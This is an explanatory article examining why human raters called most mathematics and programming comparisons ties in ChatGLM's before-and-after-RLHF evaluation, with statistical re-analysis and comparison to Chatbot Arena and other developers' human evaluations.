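# Ties in human preference judgements of mathematics and programming answers after RLHF

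## How are two AI answers compared, and what counts as a tie?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer. When human raters compared the Chinese chatbot ChatGLM before and after RLHF, they called 70% of the mathematics comparisons and 72% of the programming comparisons ties (Hou, Niu and colleagues, *ChatGLM-RLHF*, 2024). Three explanations could account for so many ties. The two versions may be equally good at mathematics and programming. Raters may be unable to check which answer is correct. Or the tie rule, which tells raters how small a difference must be to count as a tie, may be so lenient that they ignored differences they saw.

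### How human preference trains a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a vast amount of text. At that point it continues text and does not yet answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model at this stage. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it gave the right name, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar.

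Developers commonly turn a language model into an assistant in three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes these steps for InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT.

The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write good answers to sample prompts (about 13,000 for InstructGPT), and the model trains on those answers with the same next-word prediction as before. The result is the SFT model.

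Next, the SFT model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a rater marks the better one. Hou and colleagues gathered 221,866 such comparisons for ChatGLM. The developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, higher for answers that raters would tend to prefer. The ChatGLM reward model began as a copy of the SFT model.

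The last step is reinforcement learning. The SFT model answers a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model, and the final version is the RLHF model. Because the score only estimates what people want, the developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from the SFT model. No person reads the answers during this step, so human judgement affects it only through the comparisons that trained the reward model.

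Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He contrasts it with a newer method that uses verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks such as a known final answer or a set of program tests.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

A reward model produces scores, while raters produce verdicts. The usual bridge between them is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score rA and answer B has score rB, the probability that a rater picks A is

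P(A beats B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39 and exp(1) is 2.72, and the formula predicts that raters pick A with probability 7.39 / 10.11, or about 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters: 12 and 11 would give the same 73%.

For each comparison, training penalises the reward model by the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the answer the rater chose, so a less probable choice brings a larger penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. When the rater picks B, training moves the two scores closer together, and repeated picks of B eventually reverse their order.

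The formula does not allow for ties, because the chance that A wins and the chance that B wins always add up to 100%. Equal scores predict that raters would pick A half the time and B the other half. That describes a hundred raters who split evenly, each quite sure of the choice, but not a hundred raters who have no preference. Statisticians have since extended the formula to give ties their own probability, but the ChatGLM reward model uses the basic version.

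### What happens in a side-by-side evaluation

To find out whether RLHF improved a model, developers again rely on human judgements. A rater sees one prompt and two answers without model names, then chooses A, B or tie. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known public version, a website where a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the site reveals their names only after the vote. Evaluations inside companies more often use hired raters, a fixed set of prompts and written guidelines.

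The tie rate is the number of ties divided by the number of comparisons. A win rate also depends on how ties are counted. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a study of how much data such evaluations need, works through three treatments: dropping the ties, giving each model half a win, or counting them against one of the models. Suppose that in 100 comparisons model A wins 25, model B wins 15 and 60 are ties. A's win rate is 62.5% if ties are dropped, 55% if each model gets half a win per tie, and 25% if ties count against A. A's wins as a share of all comparisons are also 25%.

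| Treatment of the 60 ties | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them as a separate category | 25% | 15% |
| Drop them and use decisive comparisons only | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| Half a win to each model | 55% | 45% |
| Count them as losses for A | 25% | 75% |

A comparison is decisive when the rater picks a winner. Suppose raters call most comparisons ties, and model A wins 25 of the 40 decisive ones. Its 62.5% win rate makes it look comfortably ahead, and a reader who isn't given the tie rate won't know that raters usually had no preference. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* therefore treats results without ties as a best case for telling models apart. The common compromise is to count a tie as half a win for each model. Chatbot Arena, which ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, did much the same by entering each tie as one win plus one loss, as Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025)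 explain in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. This pulls the two models' ratings together on the assumption that a tie is evidence of equal ability, which Tang and colleagues doubt.

### Preference and correctness

Judging which answer is better liked is different from judging whether an answer is correct. Raters are usually told to consider accuracy, but only as one of several criteria. In the guidelines for ChatGLM's training comparisons, accurate information came under "helpfulness", along with fluency, logical consistency and meeting every requirement of the prompt, and raters then had to give one verdict on overall quality.

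Voters can prefer an incorrect answer in any subject, but this is easy to see in mathematics, where votes can be checked against a known answer. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) checked votes cast on Chatbot Arena between April and July 2025. They selected mathematics prompts with a definite answer, had two AI models mark every reply, and kept the 2,143 pairs on which the two models agreed. In 23% of these, exactly one answer was correct (a split pair). Voters chose the correct answer in only 74% of the split pairs, and made mistakes on complex formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots.

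Both answers were correct in 67% of the pairs, yet voters still picked a winner in 56% of those, so something other than correctness decided those votes. When Jung and colleagues had an AI model label the style of the winning answers, the most common labels were two opposing traits, conciseness (50%) and elaboration (48%). This evidence is weaker because AI marked the answers. The agreement filter also removed 630 pairs that were probably harder to mark than the rest, so the 74% may make the voters look better than they were.

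Code can also be judged on both correctness and presentation. Suppose one function sorts a list correctly but is hard to read, while another is neatly laid out but crashes when the list is empty. A rater who doesn't run them could easily prefer the second. Programmers have good reasons to care about more than whether code runs, since they have to maintain it. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, asked 73 experts to rate about 3,000 pairs of Python snippets that differed in complexity, commenting, modularity or readability, which they treated as matters of taste separate from correctness. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found that developers who accept or reject suggested code put more weight on clarity, and less on whether the code does its job, than AI judges do. Rating instructions also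 affect these preferences. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large public set of human comparisons, raters' written reasons for their verdicts on code mentioned complexity unusually often, probably because the guidelines drew attention to coding style.

A preference between two poems is much harder to check than a preference between two answers to a mathematics problem. Readers can disagree about which poem is better without either being mistaken, so it is seldom clear when what people like differs from what is right. Two poems also differ in nearly every line, which gives readers many reasons to prefer one, whereas two correct solutions to an equation end at the same number. Votes on Chatbot Arena loosely fit this pattern. Tang and colleagues had an AI model grade 3,000 prompts for difficulty and subjectivity on a scale from 0 to 5. Ties were about 1.35 times as likely on the least subjective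 prompts and 1.37 times as likely on the easiest, while the most subjective prompts more often produced a winner. Between the extremes, the grades made no significant difference.

### What a single tie button can record

A rater who presses "tie" on a mathematics or programming question may be in any of these situations:

- Both answers are right, perhaps by different routes.
- Both answers are wrong, whether they share one error or make two different ones.
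- The answers are nearly identical, as when two versions of a model write the same program with different variable names.
- The answers differ, but by too little to matter in the rater's eyes. One correct solution might skip a trivial step that the other spells out. How little is too little depends on the tie rule.
- The rater cannot tell. The proof runs to two pages, or the code needs software that the rater does not have, and neither answer looks obviously worse.

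Two answers that are both right, both wrong or nearly identical are consistent with the models being equally able, but only on that question. If any decent model can solve a problem, two correct solutions to it are no guide to how the models would do on a hard one. A judge who says "I cannot tell" may be looking at one right answer and one wrong one. Checking takes time. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students fact-check pairs of answers with a search engine, each pair took three to five minutes on average.

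Some forms separate a few of these cases. Chatbot Arena has a "both are bad" button beside "tie", but it offers both to users who are unsure, so either vote can reflect uncertainty rather than a judgement of the answers. In *ELSPR* (2025), which presents a method for cleaning the data used to train AI judges, the judge is instructed to return the letter D if the answers are equally good or if it cannot decide.

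Human raters for *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a test set of 2,205 answer pairs in seven languages, had separate buttons for "Tie" and "I am not sure". They could also reject a pair if they lacked confidence or if checking the facts would take more than 15 minutes. Few of the remaining ties should therefore come from raters who were unsure. The raters called 72.4% of the pairs a tie on truthfulness, but the same raters called only 13.8% of the same pairs a tie on overall quality. In one published example, about the first film of the actor Chris Tucker, the rater saw no difference in relevance, naturalness or safety but chose a winner on truthfulness and overall quality because one answer had the wrong film. The guidelines excluded prompts that need specialised knowledge, so these percentages do not carry over to mathematics or programming, but they show how much the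 tie rate depends on what the rater has to judge.

The share of ties also varies widely between groups of raters. On naturalness, ties made up 2.5% of the Hindi verdicts and 95.1% of the French ones, for answers to largely the same translated prompts. A gap this wide suggests that the two groups understood the tie button differently, although the models' answers may also be closer in naturalness in French than in Hindi.

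Voters can pick a winner even when there is no real difference between the answers. Jung and colleagues found more than 1,000 Chatbot Arena prompts that contained only a greeting, such as "hi there". Most models reply to such prompts in much the same way, yet voters picked a winner in 79% of them.

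## What did the ChatGLM evaluation find?

Hou and colleagues collected 400 Chinese instructions, 50 in each of eight categories, and compared answers from the SFT and RLHF versions of ChatGLM-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters. Two raters judged each pair of answers. The team set "very lenient requirements" for a tie, so that a win would mean a clear advantage.

The team also trained a version with direct preference optimization (DPO), a simpler method that adjusts the model on existing pairs of better and worse answers. This version scored slightly below the PPO version in automatic tests, so the human evaluation focused on PPO.

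The table gives the published percentages and, in brackets, the number of prompts they imply. The last column is the RLHF model's share of wins minus the SFT model's.

| Category | RLHF model wins | Ties | SFT model wins | Gain from RLHF (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 22% (11) | 72% (36) | 6% (3) | 16 |
| Mathematics | 16% (8) | 70% (35) | 14% (7) | 2 |
| Logic | 20% (10) | 64% (32) | 16% (8) | 4 |
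| Creative writing | 40% (20) | 52% (26) | 8% (4) | 32 |
| Knowledge | 36% (18) | 50% (25) | 14% (7) | 22 |
| Semantic extraction | 30% (15) | 50% (25) | 20% (10) | 10 |
| Multilingual | 32% (16) | 44% (22) | 24% (12) | 8 |
| Role-play | 42% (21) | 42% (21) | 16% (8) | 26 |
| Overall | 30% (119) | 55% (222) | 15% (59) | 15 |

Programming and mathematics had almost the same tie rate, but the RLHF model won a larger share of the decisive comparisons in programming. It won 11 of 14 there (79%), close to its 83% in creative writing, and 8 of 15 in mathematics, or about half. RLHF may therefore have improved the programming answers on the minority of prompts where raters saw a difference, but there is no sign that it helped or hurt in mathematics.

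### One verdict from two raters

The counts in brackets are inferred by assuming that the table uses one verdict for each of the 50 prompts in a category. With two raters per prompt, each category should have produced 100 verdicts. Counting them all could have given odd percentages such as 31%, but all 24 percentages in the eight category rows are even. The inferred counts also add up to 119 wins, 222 ties and 59 losses, which match the published overall figures to within rounding. Two raters who agreed on every prompt would also produce even percentages, but such complete agreement is unlikely with judgements this subjective.

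Hou and colleagues do not say how they combined the two raters' verdicts or how often the raters agreed. They may have asked the raters to discuss their disagreements, brought in a third person, or recorded a tie whenever the two differed. The choice could greatly affect the tie rate. Suppose each rater called a tie on half the prompts, and the team recorded a win only when both picked the same answer. The recorded tie rate would be 50% if the raters' ties fell on the same prompts and they agreed on the rest, but 100% if their ties fell on different prompts. Under that rule, a category where raters often disagreed could show many ties even though each rater usually had a preference.

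### How the developers read the results

Hou and colleagues concluded that RLHF worked. They reported a "distinct advantage" for the RLHF model, which won 30% of comparisons against the SFT model's 15%. Their summary describes this as "on average 15% more wins", meaning 15 percentage points. The RLHF model won twice as often as the SFT model, and its score is 57.5% if each tie counts as half a win. The developers had expected the high overall tie rate, but they did not discuss why it was higher in some categories than others.

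"ChatGLM-RLHF" reports a considerable improvement in writing but a "minimal and barely significant" one in mathematics. It describes this as consistent with the automatic tests, where writing, open questions and role-play also improved most. The paper concludes that its reward model suited creative writing and was weaker on tasks that need advanced reasoning, because human preferences lean towards style and formatting.

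The RLHF model's answers averaged about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), against 306 for the SFT model's. Hou and colleagues suggest that this extra length may explain part of the RLHF model's higher automatic scores for writing, since the AI judge tends to favour longer answers. They also say that people tend to prefer longer, well-structured answers, so length may have helped the RLHF model with human raters too.

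The ChatGLM team called the gain in programming "unexpected yet significant", since in their experience the reward model was still poor at finding errors in code. They pointed out that most of the programming prompts asked for practical guidance, such as how to set up Anaconda (a bundle of Python tools) on Linux. An installation guide can improve by becoming more complete or better organised, and a reward model can learn to recognise these improvements without being able to find bugs.

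*ChatGLM* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a report on the whole model family, suggests why RLHF did little for mathematics. It says that supervised fine-tuning already mostly aligns a model with human preferences, and it credits RLHF with reducing unwarranted refusals, unsafe answers, mixing of Chinese and English, and incoherence over long conversations. Few of these problems would decide a comparison between two solutions to an equation. The developers created a separate method for mathematics, ChatGLM-Math, which selects training data using the model's own critiques and needs no manual annotation.

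### Is the higher tie rate more than chance?

With only 50 prompts per category, some differences between tie rates will come from the choice of prompts. Hou and colleagues report no statistical tests, but readers can run them from the counts.

The difference is clearest when the three categories with the most ties (mathematics, programming and logic) are grouped together. Raters called 103 of the 150 comparisons in these categories ties (69%), compared with 119 of 250 (48%) in the other five. The gap is 21 percentage points, and its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between groups this large, is about 5 points. If the true tie rates were equal, a gap of about four standard errors would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 evaluations.

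That figure makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is, because the grouping puts the three highest tie rates on one side. Someone choosing the groups in advance might well have picked the same three categories, since they all involve reasoning towards a correct answer, but there is no way to be sure. A chi-squared test avoids this problem by comparing all eight categories without grouping them. If they all shared one tie rate, differences at least this large would occur with a probability of about 0.008, so the tie rate seems to depend on the category.

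The rates for single categories are much less certain. The 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples, runs from about 56% to 81% for mathematics, 58% to 83% for programming, and 39% to 65% for creative writing. Mathematics had 35 ties and creative writing had 26, and the probability of a gap at least that large by chance is about 0.065, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. For programming and creative writing, the probability is about 0.04. Creative writing has the most ties of the five other categories, so comparing it with mathematics gives the weakest evidence that mathematics is different. Role-play, at 42%, would give a much wider gap.

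The data therefore support the claim that raters tied more often on reasoning and programming prompts as a group. They can't show that programming produces more ties than mathematics, or mathematics more than logic, because different judgements on a few prompts would reverse either order.

### Is the RLHF model better?

The sign test is a simple way to check whether RLHF improved the answers in a category, which is a separate question from the tie rate. The test leaves out ties and treats each remaining comparison as a fair coin toss, as it would be if the two models were equally good. It then calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. This probability is the p-value, and by convention researchers call a result statistically significant when it is below 0.05.

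The RLHF model won 11 of the 14 decisive programming comparisons. A fair coin tossed 14 times lands heads 11 or more times in 470 of the 16,384 possible sequences, or 2.9%. The SFT model could equally have come out ahead, so doubling this probability gives a p-value of about 0.06.

| Category | Decisive comparisons | RLHF wins – SFT wins | RLHF share of decisive comparisons | Sign-test p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
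| Creative writing | 24 | 20–4 | 83% | 0.002 |
| Role-play | 29 | 21–8 | 72% | 0.02 |
| Knowledge | 25 | 18–7 | 72% | 0.04 |
| Programming | 14 | 11–3 | 79% | 0.06 |
| Semantic extraction | 25 | 15–10 | 60% | 0.42 |
| Multilingual | 28 | 16–12 | 57% | 0.57 |
| Logic | 18 | 10–8 | 56% | 0.81 |
| Mathematics | 15 | 8–7 | 53% | 1.0 |
| Overall | 178 | 119–59 | 67% | about 0.00001 |

The RLHF model's overall advantage is far too large to attribute to chance. Its 16-point gain in programming falls just short of the conventional threshold for statistical significance. Hou and colleagues call this gain "significant", but they may have meant "sizeable", which it is. The programming result depends on very few prompts. The p-value would have been 0.035 if one tie had been a win for the RLHF model, and 0.09 if one of its wins had been a tie.

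Testing eight categories also makes it more likely that at least one will appear significant by chance. A common, cautious correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.006, and only creative writing meets that threshold. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing evaluations, re-analyses a public comparison of many models. After a similar correction, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer statistically significant.

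The phrase "barely significant" is too strong for mathematics if it is meant statistically. The RLHF model won 8 of the 15 decisive comparisons and lost 7, which is as even as 15 comparisons can be. But the resulting p-value of 1.0 doesn't show that the models are equally good. The 95% interval for the RLHF model's gain in mathematics runs from about −13 to +17 points, so the result is compatible with a sizeable improvement or a sizeable decline.

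### How many prompts would a small gain need?

With 50 mathematics prompts, the evaluation could detect only a large gain. Fifteen comparisons were not ties, and the RLHF model needed to win at least 12 of them for the sign test to give a p-value below 0.05. Twelve wins and three losses would have been 24% and 6% of all comparisons, a gain of 18 percentage points.

The number of prompts that would reveal a smaller gain can be worked out in advance. This is called a power calculation, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluations, recommends one for finding out whether a test can settle the question at all. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a standard formula for side-by-side comparisons:

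n = (a + b)² / (4 × δ²)

Here n is the number of decisive comparisons, and δ is the margin, or how far the better model's true share of them lies above 50%. The value a depends on the test's significance threshold, and b depends on the chance we want of detecting a real gain. For the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detection, a is 1.96 and b is 0.842.

If the true gain in mathematics is the 2 points the evaluation showed, and 30% of comparisons are decisive, the RLHF model wins 16% of all comparisons and the SFT model wins 14%. The RLHF model's share of decisive comparisons is then 16/30, or 53.3%, so δ is 0.033. The formula gives about 1,770 decisive comparisons. Because only 30% of prompts produce one, the evaluation would need about 5,900 prompts, 118 times as many as it had. A 90% chance of detection would take about 7,900 prompts.

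The larger gains take far fewer prompts to detect. Assuming the true gains equal the observed ones, the formula gives about 37 prompts for creative writing and 86 for programming, though it is only approximate for numbers this small. Fifty prompts were therefore enough to detect a gain as large as the one in creative writing, but too few for the one in programming and far too few for a gain of 2 points.

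In mathematics, the difference is hard to detect mainly because the gain is small. If raters were forced to choose and picked at random whenever they would otherwise have called a tie, the RLHF model would still lead by 2 points, 51% to 49%, but the added noise would raise the number of prompts needed to detect the difference to about 19,600. Forcing a choice would help only if raters had real preferences that the tie option was hiding.

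A 2-point gap is also hard to detect in automatic tests, where a difference of that size in accuracy is often within the noise even on a benchmark of a few thousand questions (*evalci*). *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* recommends a small pilot of 30 to 100 decisive comparisons before a full evaluation. If the pilot suggests a margin of 0.05 or less, as it does here, the full evaluation will typically need around a thousand decisive comparisons, and a smaller one that finds no difference should be reported as too small to tell. By that standard, the mathematics result provides very little evidence about whether RLHF improved the model's mathematics.

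### What the prompts and models leave open

The programming category mostly tested advice about software. Hou and colleagues contrast it with HumanEval, a standard test in which a model writes short functions and a program checks whether they work. Two models asked how to install Anaconda would probably list much the same steps, so raters could often call a tie even if they had no trouble reading code. The 72% tie rate is therefore weak evidence about how often raters would tie when comparing two programs.

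The test set is internal, so outsiders can't check how hard the 50 mathematics prompts were. Hou and colleagues do not report how many of the answers to those prompts were correct, so it is unclear how many of the 35 ties were split pairs. The paper also does not report the raters' mathematical or programming training, how long they spent on each pair, or whether the order of the answers was shuffled. Zhipu AI, the company that makes ChatGLM, ran the evaluation with Tsinghua University, so the developers were evaluating their own product.

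The models are also old for the field. The SFT model is named ChatGLM-32B-2310 in a footnote to the paper, which suggests it dates from October 2023. Zeng and colleagues date the company's next generation, GLM-4, to January 2024, three months before the evaluation came out. Models that make fewer or different mistakes could produce a different share of ties on the same prompts.

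## Do other human evaluations show the same pattern?

The ChatGLM table is unusual in giving a separate tie rate for every subject. Other human evaluations tend to publish one overall tie rate, show ties only in a chart, or leave them out, so they allow only a partial check. In these studies, raters call ties in roughly a quarter to a half of comparisons, and they seem to do so somewhat more often on questions with one right answer. But none of the tie rates for mathematics or reasoning comes near 70%.

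### Ties on Chatbot Arena

The largest body of evidence comes from votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. Tang and colleagues analysed about 106,000 comparisons between 55 text models, 24,000 between 13 models that search the web, and 30,000 between 17 models that can interpret images. Roughly 30–40% of the votes in each set were ties.

Those ties probably include votes for "both are bad", which the site offers beside "tie". *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a blog post by LMArena, which runs the site, treats the two buttons as separate outcomes. So does *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). Of the votes behind that paper, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad". The sum, 35.7%, is in the middle of Tang and colleagues' range. If Tang and colleagues did merge the buttons, nearly half of their ties would be "both are bad" votes.

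Voters' standards may also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* examines a rise in "both are bad" votes, tests whether changes in the prompts, the models or the website explain it, and attributes the rest to voters. Tie rates may therefore differ from one year to the next even if the quality of the answers stays the same.

Tang and colleagues suspected that a tie reveals more about the question than about the models. Almost any model can answer a very easy question, and two models are more likely to give the same answer when only one is right. Voters tied more often on the prompts graded easiest and least subjective, which supports this. The ratio for the least subjective prompts is 1.35, so if voters tie on 35% of other prompts, they tie on about 47% of these.

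The ChatGLM raters showed a similar relative difference. They called ties 1.44 times as often in mathematics, programming and logic as in the other five categories, although their tie rates were much higher overall.

The arena result is hard to apply to mathematics for two reasons. First, the grades came from GPT-4.1, and Tang and colleagues report no check of them against human grades. Second, they examined difficulty and subjectivity separately. "What is the capital of France?" is both easy and objective, so the extra ties on easy prompts and on objective prompts may partly come from the same prompts. A hard competition problem is objective but not easy, and the analysis does not show how often voters tie on such problems.

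Easy prompts do not always produce ties. On the greeting-only prompts that Jung and colleagues found, at most 21% of votes were ties, below the usual arena rate. A greeting is easy to answer but has no single correct reply, so voters can still prefer one model's tone.

### Do evenly matched models tie more often?

If ties mainly showed that two models were equally able, they would be most common between models with similar ratings. Tang and colleagues sorted the 106,000 text comparisons by the gap between the two models' ratings and found almost no difference in the tie rate, except in the tenth of comparisons with the largest gaps. Ties there were 0.89 to 0.96 times as likely, which would lower a 35% tie rate to between 31% and 34%.

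In their second test, Tang and colleagues checked whether the practice of moving two models' ratings closer together after a tie improves the ratings. They replayed the votes in the order visitors cast them. Before each vote, the rating system predicted a win, a loss or a tie from the current ratings. It predicted a tie when the two models' estimated chances of winning were close enough, using a threshold the team had tuned on the first 5% of the votes. The system then updated the ratings using the real vote.

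The team ran the replay twice for each of four rating systems, including Bradley–Terry and Elo, once counting ties in the usual way and once leaving the ratings unchanged after a tie. Ignoring ties made the predictions 0.5% to 3% more accurate on average, depending on the system. These are relative gains, so the absolute improvement was small. For Bradley–Terry on the web-search votes, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

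The gain is still informative because the ratings improved with less data. As a control, the team discarded the same number of votes at random, and average accuracy changed by 0.1% or less. The system had to predict ties in every version of the replay, and it predicted them better when it had not learned from them. For three of the four systems, the team had tuned the tie threshold with ties included, which should, if anything, have favoured the usual method.

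These results make it risky to treat a tie as proof of equal ability, but they don't rule out that ChatGLM's ties reflect equal ability. Arena ratings reflect everything that visitors ask, so two models with the same rating may differ considerably in mathematics. Two equally good models from different developers can also write quite different answers. The RLHF version of ChatGLM began as a copy of the SFT version, so the two probably gave similar answers more often than a typical arena pair.

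### How often do arena voters tie on mathematics?

Tang and colleagues do not give a tie rate for mathematics, but the 2,143 pairs that Jung and colleagues checked make it possible to estimate one:

- **Both answers correct (67% of pairs).** Voters picked a winner in 56% of these and did not in the other 44%. This group alone contributes ties equal to about 29% of all pairs.
- **One answer correct (23%).** Voters chose the correct answer in 74% of these split pairs. At most 26% of them were ties, which adds no more than 6% of all pairs.
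- **Both answers wrong (10%).** The share of ties is unknown. If every vote here was a tie, this group adds 10%.

The tie rate for mathematics is therefore between about 29% and 46%. The upper limit applies if the 74% was calculated from all votes on split pairs, including ties. If Jung and colleagues left ties out, the limit would be higher.

This range overlaps with the 30–40% for arena votes in general. Arena voters may declare ties slightly more often on mathematics than on other subjects, but apparently not 70% of the time. The agreement filter on Jung and colleagues' pairs probably favours easy questions, which should produce more ties, so it is unlikely to explain why the tie rate is so far below ChatGLM's.

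Harder prompts may separate models better. LMArena keeps a ranking based only on the hardest prompts from expert users, and its *Studying the Frontier* recommends that ranking for telling the best models apart. This fits the idea that easy questions hide differences between models, but it is only indirect evidence about ties, because a ranking can separate models clearly even when voters often declare ties.

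### Evaluations with recruited raters

Developers' own evaluations are more like ChatGLM's, since they use recruited raters and a fixed set of prompts, but their definitions of a tie differ widely.

In the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA's trained raters scored each answer separately instead of choosing between answers. The scale had five levels of quality and a sixth for answers that completely failed to follow the instructions. Raters saw three answers to each of 136 prompts, in random order, and NVIDIA converted their scores into wins, ties and losses against GPT-4-1106-preview. Nemotron-4 340B won 28.19% of the comparisons, tied 46.57% and lost 25.24%.

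The percentages match 115 wins, 190 ties and 103 losses out of 408, or exactly three verdicts per prompt. NVIDIA therefore seems to have counted each rater's verdict separately, so disagreement between raters can't have created any of its ties. The ChatGLM table, by contrast, appears to contain one combined verdict per prompt.

A tie here means that a rater gave both answers the same score, which can easily happen when the scale has few levels. If raters place every answer in one of the top two levels, and each level is equally likely for either model, about half the comparisons will be ties, even if the raters would have preferred one answer in a side-by-side comparison. The 46.57% tie rate may therefore be due as much to the scale as to the models.

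NVIDIA's evaluation provides little information about mathematics. Its 136 prompts covered ten categories, or about 14 prompts each, and most of the categories came from InstructGPT's list of common uses, such as rewriting text and extracting information. Prompts on pure reasoning were in a miscellaneous category with adversarial prompts. NVIDIA shows the tie rate for each category only in a chart.

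Raters in this evaluation answered a separate question about whether each answer was too short, too long or about right, which helped to keep their preferences about length out of the quality score. They judged the length about right for 79% of Nemotron's answers and 74% of GPT-4's. The same question would have been useful in the ChatGLM evaluation.

The developers of Qwen, a Chinese model family, ran an evaluation closer to ChatGLM's in subject matter. They wrote 300 Chinese instructions on topics including creative writing, coding and mathematics, and asked three raters to rank several models' answers. The RLHF version of the 14-billion-parameter model did clearly better than the SFT version. But the developers reported both as results against GPT-3.5, and two versions that each beat GPT-3.5 on a prompt may still differ from each other. The results support the general finding that raters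 prefer a model after RLHF, but the chart gives wins, ties and losses for all 300 instructions together, so it can't show whether raters tied more on mathematics than on writing.

Meta's evaluation of Llama 3 405B was much larger. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes about 7,000 prompts, 60% of them hard, and gives separate win rates for coding and reasoning. Raters could call one answer "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other, or call the two about the same. Meta counted only "better" and "much better" as wins, and its published win rates exclude ties. Meta does not explain how it handled "slightly better" verdicts, but it most likely treated them as ties and excluded them too.

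If so, a win rate could depend on a small share of the comparisons. Suppose that in 100 coding comparisons, raters call 30 pairs the same and find one answer slightly better in 40. The published win rate would then describe only the remaining 30. Raters did prefer some models over others on these subjects: Llama 3 beat GPT-4 on multi-turn reasoning and coding, and trailed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in coding and reasoning. But the win rates don't show how often raters had no clear preference.

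*TencentLLMEval* (Xie, Yao and colleagues, 2023) replaced the single tie option with "equally good" and "equally bad". It also let raters skip specialist questions they could not judge, and domain experts reviewed those questions later. Skipping should have reduced the number of ties from raters who were unsure.

Three raters judged each of 5,140 pairs of answers from 11 models. Their agreement, measured as the share of rater pairs who chose the same option, was highest for reasoning, at 0.81. It was 0.60 for text generation and 0.49 for long conversations. High agreement on reasoning could mean that the raters saw a clear winner, or that they all saw two correct answers and chose "equally good". Tie rates by subject would show which explanation is right.

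*UltraFeedback* (2023), which presents a large collection of AI feedback for training models, reports a tie rate for reasoning. Three people judged 266 pairs of answers, and the majority decided each verdict. They called more ties than GPT-4 did on the same pairs. The people and GPT-4 mostly agreed on writing and question answering, but on coding, mathematics and logic, GPT-4 called fewer ties and recorded more losses for the project's own models.

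The paper's final result on reasoning tasks was 42.1% wins, 26.3% ties and 31.6% losses, which closely matches the human verdicts. The tie rate is much lower than ChatGLM's 64% to 72% for comparable subjects. It comes from only part of a small test, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap. One likely reason is that the project compared its models with other systems, which would usually give less similar answers than two versions of the same model.

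### What happens when one model is much better at reasoning?

In September 2024, OpenAI reported nearly the opposite of the ChatGLM result, in which the largest gain was in creative writing and the smallest was in mathematics. OpenAI's model o1-preview had learned through reinforcement learning to work through a long chain of reasoning before answering. Human trainers compared anonymous answers from o1-preview and the earlier GPT-4o to challenging, open-ended prompts, and voted for the one they preferred. According to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), they chose o1-preview "by a large margin" in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some language tasks.

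OpenAI presented the win rates in a chart, and the accompanying text gives no percentages, number of votes or rule for ties. A large margin could therefore include many comparisons in which the trainers had no real preference. If they had to pick a side and chose at random in 60 of 100 comparisons, and o1-preview won 30 of the other 40, its win rate would be about 60%.

The result nevertheless shows that people can notice better reasoning when the improvement is large enough. The two models were far apart on automatic tests. On MATH, a set of competition problems, o1-preview answered 85.5% correctly and GPT-4o 60.3%, so o1-preview must have been right and GPT-4o wrong on at least a quarter of the problems. On AIME, a harder competition for American high-school students, the scores were 44.6% and 9.3%. With gaps this large, many pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, which gives a rater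 who can recognise the correct answer a good reason to pick a winner.

Very hard questions can hide a gap between models, just as very easy ones can. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had similar overall win rates in mathematics and coding because both failed some of the hard questions, but GPT-4 was still significantly better in direct comparisons.

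### Public data on code

Programming votes should be especially useful when voters can run the programs, as they can on the website behind *BigCodeArena* (2025). The site shows both results only after both models have finished, so that voters don't reward the faster one. Voters can also choose a tie or "both bad".

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* re-analyses 4,731 of these conversations and reports a "near-tie" figure of 41%, compared with 17.6% for Chatbot Arena. The analysis discards votes for "tie" and "both bad", then measures how close two models' win rates are to 50%, so these figures are not tie rates. Two models that win about equally often count as a near-tie even if every voter had a strong preference.

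The 41% suggests that running the code did not make it easy to tell the models apart. According to the paper, preferences about code depend on readability, efficiency and interface design as well as on whether the code runs. The choice of models may also matter, because BigCodeArena's votes covered only ten, and a narrower range of models would be more closely matched.

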